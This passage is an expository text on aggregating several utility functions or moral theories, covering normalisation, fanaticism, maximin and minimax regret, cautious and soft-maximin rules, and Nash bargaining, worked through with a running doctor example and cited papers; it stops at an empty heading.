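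Danan and colleagues drop the assumption that preferences are complete, giving each individual i a set of utility functions Uᵢ and society a set U₀. If society respects every unanimous weak preference, and a technical condition holds, then every function in U₀ is a weighted sum, with no negative weights, of one function from each individual's set. Society can be more decisive than the individuals, because settling on one function from each set and one list of weights gives it a complete ranking. It can also be less decisive, as when two people with complete preferences form a society that ranks only the pairs they agree on.

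If society is required to respect only unanimous indifference, the sum can include two functions from the same person's set, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. In the paper's example, society's utility is u₁ + 2a₂ − b₂, where a₂ and b₂ both come from the second person's set, and no single function from that set could replace the pair.

This result weakens the case for a single weighted sum. An agent can respect every agreement among its members and satisfy all the axioms except completeness while keeping a range of weights. Harsanyi's argument leads to one set of weights only if the overall ranking must be complete.

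### Matching the scales

A member's utility function has no fixed unit, so the weights mean nothing until someone has matched the scales. With equal weights, multiplying all the kindness scores by ten would turn the doctor's tie into 0.5 for A and 5 for B. Adding a constant to a member's scores doesn't change the ranking, because it shifts every option's total by the same amount.

When an agent is unsure which ethical theory is right, the choice of a common scale can determine which theory controls its decisions. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss an agent who is unsure whether to maximise total or average wellbeing. If the agent matches the two theories' scales in worlds with a single person, the total view will decide almost every real choice that affects the size of the population, even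 if the agent has much more credence in the average view, because adding a person to a world of billions changes the total far more than the average. If the agent matches them in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view decides almost all of these choices instead. Nothing in either theory favours one matching point over another.

Gustafsson argues that if all moral theories measured the same quantity on a universal scale, the arbitrariness would move into the credences. On one version of utilitarianism, everything would matter twice as much as on another, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version over the other. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined, and that any theory of choice under moral uncertainty must produce pathological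 results.

Normalisation sets the members' scales by a rule. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for every member, and Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for moral theories. Variance normalisation divides each member's scores by their standard deviation, so that every member's scores have the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

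The two methods give the same result for the doctor's original scores, because the two members' scores are the same numbers in a different order. But suppose the honesty function scores the half-truth no higher than a lie, the kindness function scores it 0.5, and the doctor treats the two members as rival theories with credences of 0.52 and 0.48.

| Option | Member 1 (honesty) | Member 2 (kindness) | Total with range normalisation | Total with variance normalisation |
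|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Both members already have a range of 1, so range normalisation changes nothing and A wins. The standard deviations are about 0.47 for honesty and 0.41 for kindness. Dividing by them raises the top score to 2.12 for honesty and 2.45 for kindness, so B wins. Honesty gets less weight because its scores are all at one extreme or the other, which increases their variance but not their range. The two methods pick different options whenever the credence in honesty is between 0.5 and about 0.54.

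The disagreement can be far larger. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine someone who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible result is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation treats lying as being as bad as going from the best utilitarian result to the worst, so she must not lie, even if her credence in the absolute rule were one in a hundred million. Variance normalisation gives the absolute rule less influence, because the utilitarian theory rates most options close together and few as extreme.

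### The argument for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord want theories with equal credence to have equal influence on decisions, which they call "equal say". They offer two ways to measure influence. The geometric one treats a theory's scores for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score every option the same, and so have no influence, lie on a straight line. A theory's distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so putting all theories at the same distance equalises their variance.

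The result depends on the definition of distance. If the distance between two points is the largest gap on any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. The paper favours ordinary straight-line distance, which treats all directions alike, but says it isn't obviously the right choice.

The other measure adapts the idea of voting power. If we start out completely uncertain about how credence will be divided among the theories, a tiny increase in the credence of any theory should improve the expected decision by the same amount on that theory's own scale. The paper proves that only variance normalisation achieves this. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change is worth, the argument instead favours equalising the average gap between pairs of options. Variance normalisation is the only method that both arguments support.

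This is a reasonable case for variance over range, but it assumes that theories should have equal say. It's hard to see how one could be unfair to a theory in the way one can be unfair to a person, and some theories may imply that more is at stake. The paper reports that its authors disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on this research, concludes that the search for a principled method in a certain sense failed, because no normalisation clearly stood out. Equal say is easier to defend when the members are different people.

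Measuring the spread also requires deciding which options to include. Including only the available ones can make the choice depend on an option nobody would take. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do.

| Application | All sentient creatures | Humans only |
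|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal. Without the rat project, both theories have a range of 10, and eradicating the disease wins. With it, the first theory's range grows to 70. Cash transfers now get 10/70 + 10/10, or about 1.14, and eradicating the disease gets 15/70 + 9/10, or about 1.11. So adding the rat project, which would never win, moves the money from eradicating the disease to cash transfers. Variance normalisation produces the same switch.

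Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over options that no other option dominates. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to measure it across all the choices the agent might ever face, weighted by how likely each seemed before the agent had any evidence. They show that any method using only the available options can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices. Their broader measure also allows a lie to be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a serious one for a Kantian. But an agent will rarely know where an option falls in such a huge distribution, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that what one should do now depends on what one believed at the start.

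### When a small credence decides

Even after someone has matched the scales, far more may be at stake on one theory than on another, so a theory the agent thinks very unlikely can decide the choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose an agent has 0.99 credence in a theory on which X is better than Y by 10, and 0.01 credence in a theory on which Y is better than X by 1,000. The expected advantage of X is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and that of Y is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so MEC recommends Y, although the agent is 99% sure that X is better. If the stakes on the second theory were a million, a credence of one in 100,000 in that theory would be enough for MEC to recommend Y.

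Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But she has read that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. So she spends nearly all her time and money on relieving insect suffering, even though she believes the project is almost certainly worthless.

One reply is to normalise the range over X and Y alone, which makes both stakes equal, so X wins by 0.99 to 0.01. But with only two options, this method always follows the more credible theory, and that isn't always sensible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also describe someone who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems right for this person to avoid meat, but range normalisation over the two meals would favour eating it. Normalisation also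 wouldn't help Heiyau much, because her doubt is about whether insects are sentient. That doubt can arise within a single moral theory, and ordinary expected value would still favour helping the insects.

A limit on the stakes also works in the simple case. If no difference between options can exceed 500, Y's expected advantage falls to 5 and X wins. But the limit is hard to justify. On the total view, an extra happy life adds the same value however many there are already, so a limit changes the theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any decision theory that avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid, because under it even an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff can't make up for an arbitrarily small drop in its probability.

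The remaining option is to accept the verdict. Expected utility theory already has the same consequence for tiny empirical probabilities of enormous outcomes, so a defender of MEC can say that the problem of fanaticism is not specific to MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that fanaticism is clearly objectionable or reasonably avoidable.

Realistic stakes may also be less lopsided than the examples suggest. *Moral Uncertainty* considers Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. A donor who doubts this may think she has good reason to spend the money on herself if he is wrong. On the book's rough estimate, keeping the money if he is right is between ten and a hundred times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong. She should then give if her credence in his view is at least 10%, and may keep the money if her credence is below 1%.

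Accepting the verdict seems reasonable for credences of this size. Accepting it is much harder when the credence is one in a trillion, because nobody can distinguish that credence from one a hundred times smaller, and the decision may depend on the difference.

### Rules that need no common scale

An agent can avoid comparing theories by following whichever one it finds most credible, a rule philosophers call "my favourite theory". In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version in which, if the favourite theory permits several options, the agent uses its second favourite to choose among them, and so on down the list.

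The rule ignores the stakes and also depends on how the agent counts theories. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival. She then notices that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, each with 30%, so under the rule she should follow the rival. Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two theories count as one if she is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree.

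*Moral Uncertainty* objects that this splits theories too finely. Suppose an agent has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions agree about the present choice but would disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories. The agent must then follow utilitarianism despite being 98% sure that utilitarianism is wrong about this choice. Gustafsson replies that the rule can count the 98 versions as one theory if there is a good reason to do so.

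Some theories may rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. In Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it seems meaningless to ask which gap is larger. For such theories, MacAskill proposed adapting the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. An option's score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent multiplies the option's score on each theory by its credence in that theory, then adds the results.

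On the doctor's original scores, honesty ranks the options A, C, B and kindness ranks them B, C, A. With credences of 0.52 and 0.48, A's total is 0.52 × 2 − 0.48 × 2 = 0.08, C's is 0 and B's is −0.08, so A wins. Now add B′, a clumsier version of the comforting falsehood that both members rank just below B. A's total rises to 0.52 × 3 − 0.48 × 3 = 0.12, but B's rises to 0.48 × 3 − 0.52 × 1 = 0.92. Under this rule, the doctor should now tell the falsehood, only because a worse version of it was added to the options. *Moral Uncertainty* acknowledges that the Borda rule is sensitive to how the options are divided. The agent could count near-duplicates as one option, but would then need a rule for what counts as a near-duplicate.

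Gustafsson now rejects "my favourite theory" because of a problem that also affects the Borda rule. Suppose an agent has 0.5 credence in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory the argument supports, the agent will then choose between a safe option worth 4 on both theories and a risky option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. "My favourite theory" recommends the risky option either way. But if the first theory is correct, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so the expected value of this plan on the first theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the same calculation gives 3.4 on the second. Always choosing the safe option would give 4 on both.

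The Borda rule, range normalisation and variance normalisation all recommend the same inferior plan if the agent applies them to each choice separately. With two options and two opposed theories, all three favour the more credible theory. Gustafsson also constructs a longer example in which the stakes don't depend on which theory the argument supports.

MEC avoids the problem as long as the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories. If their units count equally, the agent always takes the safe option. If the first theory's units count ten times as much, it takes the risk only when the argument supports the first theory. This plan has an expected value of 4.6 on the first theory and 2.8 on the second, and no other plan does better on both. Gustafsson concludes that MEC may be the best approach even if the exchange rates are arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer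 at least one version of it to bargaining between theories.

### One ranking in place of a committee

Once an agent has fixed the scales and weights, it can compare any two options. At equal weights the doctor is indifferent between A and B, and prefers the slightly improved truth A+, at (1.1, 0.1), to B by 0.6 to 0.5, whereas the committee was still undecided after the same improvement. The weighted sum is a completion of the committee's preferences, and as long as every weight is positive, no other option dominates the one with the highest sum.

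Adding the functions up with weights helps when the agent is uncertain about something that has an answer. Suppose several reward functions are rival estimates of what one person wants, all measured by how much of her time she would give up for an outcome. The weights are then beliefs that evidence can correct, and the agent needs a single ranking. Weights can also make sense for a group of people who have agreed on how to compare their gains and losses and how much each person should count, but that agreement is a judgement about fairness that doesn't follow from the theorem.

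The weights are arbitrary when the members represent incomparable values, because there is no exchange rate to estimate. Two doctors with the same values might do opposite things because one gives honesty a weight of 0.52 and the other 0.48, and neither would have made a mistake. Arbitrary weights may still be worth having because they make decisions consistent. But the final ranking doesn't show which comparisons the members agreed on and which depended on the weights. A powerful search for the highest total can also magnify any error in the scales.

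The theorem of Danan and colleagues allows a range of weights, which is less arbitrary than a single weight. On an agreed scale, a doctor who is sure that honesty deserves a weight between 0.3 and 0.4 can choose B without settling on an exact number.

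## Choosing by the least satisfied member

A doctor who can't name even a range of weights for honesty and kindness could try instead not to do too badly on either. Maximin scores each option by the lowest expected utility that any member gives it, and picks the option with the highest such score:

choose x to maximise minᵢ uᵢ(x).

Minimax regret works with shortfalls. A member's regret for an option is the gap between that option and the best one available, on the member's own scores. The rule finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest:

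choose x to minimise maxᵢ [max over y of uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)].

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rules pick C, the half-truth that E-admissibility excludes, over A and B. If the doctor may toss a coin, both rules pick the fair toss between A and B. A biased coin would push one member's score below 0.5.

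The two rules agree here because each member's favourite scores 1. They can disagree when one member has little to gain. Suppose the doctor has only two letters to choose from, a frank one at (1, 0.2) and an evasive one at (0.3, 0.3). Maximin picks the evasive letter, giving up 0.7 on honesty to gain 0.1 on kindness. Minimax regret picks the frank letter, because its largest regret is 0.1 and the evasive letter's is 0.7.

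In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006), Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues recommend minimax regret for software that chooses for a user whose utility function it knows only roughly. They imagine an adversary who sees the software's choice and then picks the utility function that makes the user regret the choice most, out of all those that fit what the user has said. The regret under that function is a guaranteed limit on what the user can lose. Averaging over likely utility functions gives no such guarantee, and they mention that this has caused trouble with procurement clients, who don't want to miss out on savings even when the chance of that is low.

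The software also uses the largest regret to decide when to stop asking questions, and asks the user for more detail if it is too high. In their experiments, a few questions often made the regret very low, and questions about whatever mattered for the current recommendation worked much better than questions that reduced uncertainty evenly. Asking questions is a good answer to the complaint that the rule is too pessimistic, but only when the committee consists of rival guesses about one person. If honesty and kindness are truly incomparable, asking more questions won't help the doctor.

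Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that an irrelevant option can change the choice under minimax regret. Suppose the doctor could also recite every grim statistic, an option that scores 2 on honesty and −1 on kindness. Member 1's best score is now 2, so the largest regrets become 1 for A, 2 for B, 1.6 for C and 2 for the recital. Adding the recital changes the rule's choice from the half-truth to the blunt truth, even though the recital is not chosen.

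### A full ranking, on borrowed scales

Maximin avoids that problem because an option's lowest score is the same whatever else is available. The rule therefore ranks every option and every lottery in one fixed order, as Schervish and colleagues note. It prefers the slightly improved truth A+, at (1.1, 0.1), to B because A+'s lowest score is 0.1 and B's is 0, whereas the committee left that pair undecided. If one option dominates another, maximin never ranks the dominating option lower, but can leave the two tied. For example, an option at (0.4, 0.9) ties with C. Leximin, the usual fix, breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

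The ranking has no explicit weights, but it depends heavily on how someone has matched the members' scales. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores doesn't affect the ranking under a weighted sum or minimax regret, but it can change which option maximin picks. If every kindness score goes up by 1, A has scores of 1 and 1, and maximin picks it over C. So for maximin, the members' scales need a common zero as well as a common unit.

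A change of unit affects the two rules in opposite ways. If the kindness scores are multiplied by ten, minimax regret picks B, because the largest possible loss is now in kindness. Maximin still picks C from the three basic options, but if the doctor can use a biased coin, it now picks a coin that gives A ten times out of eleven. This favors honesty, because a small chance of B is now enough to give kindness a comparable score.

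Maximin also ignores credences. A moral theory that the agent thinks has one chance in a thousand of being true counts as much as one it is nearly sure of, and if the unlikely theory scores every option lower than the other theories do, it alone determines the choice. In a weighted sum, a theory with so little credence would determine the choice only if the stakes were large enough. The result of maximin therefore depends heavily on which functions are in the set. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent (2022)*, which applies worst-case choice to financial risk, starts from a best guess at the utility function and admits only functions within a fixed distance of it. AI researchers must also decide which functions to include when they take the lowest score from a group of learned reward models.

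### Paying to avoid information

Harsanyi's theorem implies that no complete ranking can put C above both A and B if it also satisfies Independence and respects the members' agreements. Maximin puts C above both and respects the members' agreement that the toss beats C, so it must violate Independence. For example, maximin ranks C above A, by 0.4 to 0. If a fair coin mixes each of them with B, the mixture of C and B scores (0.2, 0.7) and the mixture of A and B scores (0.5, 0.5), so the ranking reverses, by 0.5 to 0.2. Maximin also ranks the toss between A and B above both A and B, which no expected-utility maximiser could do.

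An agent could simply have such a taste for mixing. *Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni 2002) gives the exact conditions under which an agent ranks lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a set of functions. One condition is a weaker form of Independence that applies only to mixing with the best possible outcome. More generally, *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio 2009) shows that if an agent never considers mixing harmful, its choices reveal pessimism about how to value outcomes. Neither result implies that the taste is irrational, but the taste has odd consequences when the agent makes a series of choices.

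Schervish and colleagues note that rankings that violate Independence lead to incoherence in some sequences of choices. For example, an agent with no settled probability for some event can pay 0.40 for a coin lottery. On heads, it gets a bet worth 1 if the event happens, and on tails, a bet worth 1 if it doesn't. The lottery has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the event's probability, so buying it has an expected net gain of 0.10. Alternatively, the agent can see the coin first, and then either pay 0.35 for the corresponding bet or receive 0.05 and not bet. This second offer is the first one plus a look at the coin, the freedom to back out, and an extra 0.05.

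A maximin agent turns down the free information. Suppose the event's probability may lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, as in the example from Schervish and colleagues. Once the coin has landed, the agent values the single bet it faces at its worst case, which is 0.25, or −0.10 after paying 0.35. It would therefore take the 0.05 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Since it can foresee this, it values the second offer at 0.05 and prefers to buy the lottery unseen for 0.10, which means it puts a negative value on free information.

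A two-member committee does the same. In the doctor's case, with payments that cost both members equally, the scores are:

| Course of action | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the toss unseen for 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After heads, pay 0.35 for A | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| After tails, pay 0.35 for B | −0.35 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Take the 0.05 either way | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
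| Plan to pay 0.35 either way | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An agent using maximin takes the 0.05 after either result, so it buys the toss unseen. E-admissibility doesn't lead to this choice. The plan in the last row is worth 0.15 on any weighting, so seeing the coin first is always worth more than the 0.10 from buying unseen. Paying after heads is better if member 1's weight is above 0.4, and paying after tails is better if it is below 0.6. At least one of these is true of every weighting, so no single weighting makes taking the 0.05 better after both results. An agent that used one weighting after heads and another after tails could still end up with 0.05 either way, so E-admissibility prevents this only if the agent judges the whole plan by a single weighting.

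The maximin agent is still safe from a sure loss on bets it holds at the same time. Schervish and colleagues' proof for maximality and E-admissibility also works for maximin, under which the agent chooses a bet over no bet only if the bet's lowest expected value is above zero. Similarly, if every member gains from each of several deals, every member gains from the whole package. The agent in the sequential example doesn't lose money either, though it ends up with 0.10 when it could have had 0.15.

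### Sticking to a plan

The agent gets into difficulty because it takes the minimum twice, once before the coin toss and once after. Before the toss, each member has an even chance of getting its favourite outcome, so the lowest expected score is 0.5. After the toss, one member has lost, and the lowest score is 0. If the agent could commit itself to giving up 0.35 whatever the coin showed, it would get 0.15 on both members' scores and would accept the second offer. Philosophers use the term "resolute choice" for following through on such a plan.

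After heads, though, taking the 0.05 has a higher lowest score than paying for A, so the agent needs a reason to keep to its plan. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that agents who violate Independence shouldn't evaluate what remains of a plan as if its other branches had never existed. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. The child who loses asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother prefers tossing to giving. She refuses because that child has already had a fair chance.

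This is convincing when the members are people, but less so when they are moral theories and a doctor is unsure which is correct. Telling a patient a comforting falsehood is no more honest because the coin might have come up heads. It also seems odd for the doctor to do what now looks worse by maximin because a theory had a chance of being followed earlier.

Resolute choice also has practical drawbacks. The agent must remember its plan and be able to keep to it, and its next choice depends on when it started planning. An agent that starts deliberating after heads will take the 0.05, while one that started before the toss will pay, even though they have the same values and options. This may be acceptable for an agent that can bind itself, but one that can't has to predict its later choices, so it will still buy the toss unseen.

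### Less extreme forms of caution

Some rules keep maximin's concern for low scores without its strictness. The economists' model of cautious expected utility changes what the members report. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, consider lotteries over money and ask what sure amount each utility function treats as equal to the lottery. This is its certainty equivalent. The agent then values the lottery at the lowest one:

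V(p) = min over v of v⁻¹(Eₚ[v]),

where Eₚ[v] is the lottery's expected utility on v. (With an infinite set, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum.) Someone who thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing might be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 will pay at most $3,500. Money provides the common scale, so multiplying a member's scores or adding a constant to them makes no difference. Every member values a sure $3,000 at $3,000, so caution affects only risky options.

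The model fits a well-known departure from expected utility. Most people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet many of them also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so this combination of choices violates Independence. Two utility functions are enough to produce both choices. In the paper's example, one function values the 80% chance at about $2,904, below the sure $3,000. The other gives the lower values for the second pair, about $535 for the 20% chance and $530 for the 25% chance.

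Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also prove that an agent's incomplete preferences over money lotteries have exactly one cautious completion, which uses the same set of utility functions and follows the motto "when in doubt, go with certainty." *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) traces loss aversion and people's reluctance to part with what they own to the same combination of caution and doubt about which utility to use. But in the 2015 model, all the members agree that more money is better and disagree only about risk. The doctor's two members disagree about A and B even when both are certain, and the model cannot settle that disagreement.

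Another approach gives some weight to the best case. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) studies agents who prefer one option to another only if its worst-case and best-case values are both higher. The paper works with sets of probabilities, but the same rule can be applied to a committee's lowest and highest scores. It leaves A and C incomparable, and ranks A+ above B, since 0.1 is more than 0 and 1.1 is more than 1. Adding α times the lowest score to (1 − α) times the highest gives a full ranking. A then gets 1 − α and C gets 0.4, so C wins if α is above 0.6. With more than two members, though, the rule ignores every score between the lowest and the highest.

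*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards (2024)* describes smooth versions of maximin that use all the scores, for agents with several reward functions. A natural one averages the scores with weights proportional to e^(−αuᵢ), so that low scores count for more. As α grows, the average approaches the minimum. But this average can fall when a score rises. With α = 1, an option with scores (1, 0) gets about 0.27 and an option with scores (2, 0) gets about 0.24, even though the second dominates the first.

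Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, 2022) avoid this by passing each score through an increasing curve that flattens as it rises, and adding the results. Their ELA function is 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. Their preferred function, SFELLA, uses the same curve for scores at or below zero and ln(x + 1) for scores above it, so large gains still count.

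| Option | Plain sum | SFELLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Fair coin, using expected scores | 1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

ELA puts C above A, while SFELLA narrowly puts A above C. The zero point matters here too, because SFELLA would also put C above A if every score were lower by 1.

The last row applies the curve to each member's expected score, so the toss beats both A and B, and Independence fails as it does under maximin. The doctor could instead apply the curve to each outcome and then average. Independence would then hold, but under ELA the toss would score 0.63 and lose to C, although both members prefer the toss. Harsanyi's theorem makes this dilemma unavoidable for any complete ranking that isn't a weighted sum, so softening the rule makes the conflict milder but doesn't remove it.

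Smith and colleagues tested their functions on agents learning small grid puzzles. One objective rewarded finishing the task and another penalised side effects, such as leaving dropped bottles on the floor. A separate performance score, hidden from the agents, measured what the designers wanted. The rival method first tried to reach a threshold on side effects and only then pursued the task. The average performance scores during training were:

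| Puzzle | SFELLA | Threshold method | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles that break | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Bottles that don't break | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors to close behind the agent | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Box to push out of the way | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA beat the threshold method on three puzzles out of four, mostly because it learned faster. It did far worse in the box puzzle, where the quick route pushes the box irretrievably into a corner. Multiplying the side-effect penalty by ten raised its score there to 10.92. In the breakable-bottles puzzle, multiplying the penalty by a hundred lowered SFELLA's score to −3.49, while the plain sum reached 6.05. The experiment didn't include strict maximin, so we can't tell how much the softening itself helped. But the results show that a soft rule can depend as much as a weighted sum does on well-chosen scales.

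## Bargaining between the members

Weighted sums and worst-case rules require the members' scores to be on a common scale. People with different aims can compromise without such a scale. For example, a buyer and a seller can agree on a price without asking whether the sale matters more to one than to the other. An agent could similarly imagine a representative for each member of its committee and work out what deal they would make.

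In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution for two people who can both gain by cooperating but would prefer different deals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral theories, using a version that gives a theory more bargaining power if the agent has more credence in it:

choose x to maximise (u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here pᵢ is the agent's credence in member i, and d is the disagreement point, which is what each member gets if bargaining fails. Each bracket is one member's gain from the deal. The agent considers only options that give every member at least its disagreement score, because no representative would accept a loss.

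Rescaling a member's scores doesn't change which option wins. Multiplying member 2's scores by ten, for example, makes its gain from every option ten times larger, so every product grows by the same factor, 10^p₂. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores, including its disagreement score, leaves its gains unchanged. Splitting a theory with 60% credence into two identical copies with 30% each also has no effect, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, but the same split can change the choice under "My favourite theory".

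Suppose both of the doctor's members get 0 if bargaining fails, and the doctor has equal credence in them and no coin to flip. The exponents are then equal, so we can leave them out without changing the order. The half-truth C has a product of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. C wins because the blunt truth A and the comforting falsehood B each give one member no gain, which makes their products 0.

Suppose the doctor can now use lotteries and has credences of 0.6 in honesty and 0.4 in kindness. Choosing A with probability q and B otherwise gives a product of q^0.6 × (1 − q)^0.4. This is highest at q = 0.6, where it is about 0.51, compared with 0.4 for C. The doctor should therefore tell the blunt truth with probability 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the probabilities match the credences whenever two theories disagree about two basic options and the disagreement point gives each theory its worse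 option.

If C's score rises to 0.7 on both members, the Nash solution picks C outright for any credence in honesty between 0.3 and 0.7. A weighted sum of the scores also picks C in that range, but the two rules differ outside it. At a credence of 0.8, the weighted sum picks A, while the Nash solution is a lottery that gives A with probability one-third and C with probability two-thirds.

### Why multiply the gains?

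Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four axioms that lead to the plain product without exponents:

- Rescaling a bargainer's utility function doesn't change the solution.
- No available option dominates the solution.
- Bargainers with the same utility function and the same disagreement score get the same result.
- Removing an option that the bargainers wouldn't have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

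In the proof for two bargainers, we take the option with the highest product of gains, counting lotteries as options, and rescale both utility functions so that each bargainer gains exactly 1 from it. No available option can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of that option into the first would raise the product above 1. If the bargainers could choose any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less, their positions would be symmetric, so by the second and third axioms they would get 1 each. By the fourth axiom, they still get 1 each when we remove the options that aren't actually available. Unequal credences require dropping the third axiom, since the bargainers no longer start as equals.

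The fourth axiom is more controversial, because a bargainer whose best possible result improves might reasonably hope for more. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that replacing it with an axiom called monotonicity leads to a different solution for two people. Roughly, monotonicity requires that adding options never makes anyone worse off if each person's best possible result stays the same. Their solution gives each person the same fraction of their own largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

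Suppose the doctor thinks of a gentle truth that scores (0.75, 0.75). Both solutions pick it over A, B and any lottery. Then the doctor finds another wording that scores (1, 0.7). The Nash solution switches to the new wording, so kindness drops from 0.75 to 0.7 although the doctor has only gained an option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution mixes the new wording with B, so that each member gets about 0.77. For two members, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is maximin with each member's scores set to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best available result. The standard version does not take credences into account, which makes it less useful when the members are rival moral theories.

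### If the members can't agree

Separate agents would each do something if they didn't reach a deal, so what would happen without one is a matter of fact. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) treats a compromise between agents with different values in causally disconnected parts of the universe as a bargaining problem, and even those agents would each do something if they didn't cooperate. But moral theories in one person's head don't literally negotiate, so nothing determines what would happen if they failed to agree.

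Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would choose the disagreement point so that the bargaining theory as a whole gives sensible results. One candidate, which they call the anti-utopia point, gives each theory the worst score it could get from the available options. Another is a "random dictator" lottery, in which each theory's chance of deciding alone equals its credence. A third is an outcome fixed in some other way, such as doing nothing.

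The choice affects the result. The table shows what the doctor should do with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, if saying nothing would score 0 on honesty and 0.5 on kindness.

| Disagreement point | Scores | Solution with C at 0.4 | Solution with C at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst available scores | (0, 0) | A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | C |
| Random dictator | (0.6, 0.4) | A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | C with probability 0.88, otherwise A |
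| Saying nothing | (0, 0.5) | A with probability 0.3, otherwise B | C |

With C at 0.4, the silence option halves the chance of the blunt truth. Kindness scores fairly well without a deal, so its representative can hold out for more. A good compromise makes the disagreement point matter less, as the last column shows.

Using the worst available scores as the disagreement point can also bring back a problem with normalisation, in which adding a dominated option changes the winner. In the case of the grant-maker with four applications, the disease project wins if we take the worst scores only from undominated options. Its gains are 5 on the theory that counts all sentient creatures and 9 on the theory that counts only humans, for a product of 45, while cash transfers have a product of 0. If we include the pointless experiment on rats, the first theory's disagreement score drops from 10 to −50.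 Cash transfers then win with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to ignore dominated options when setting the disagreement point. They make the same change to normalisation, so neither approach has the advantage here.

### High stakes and low credence

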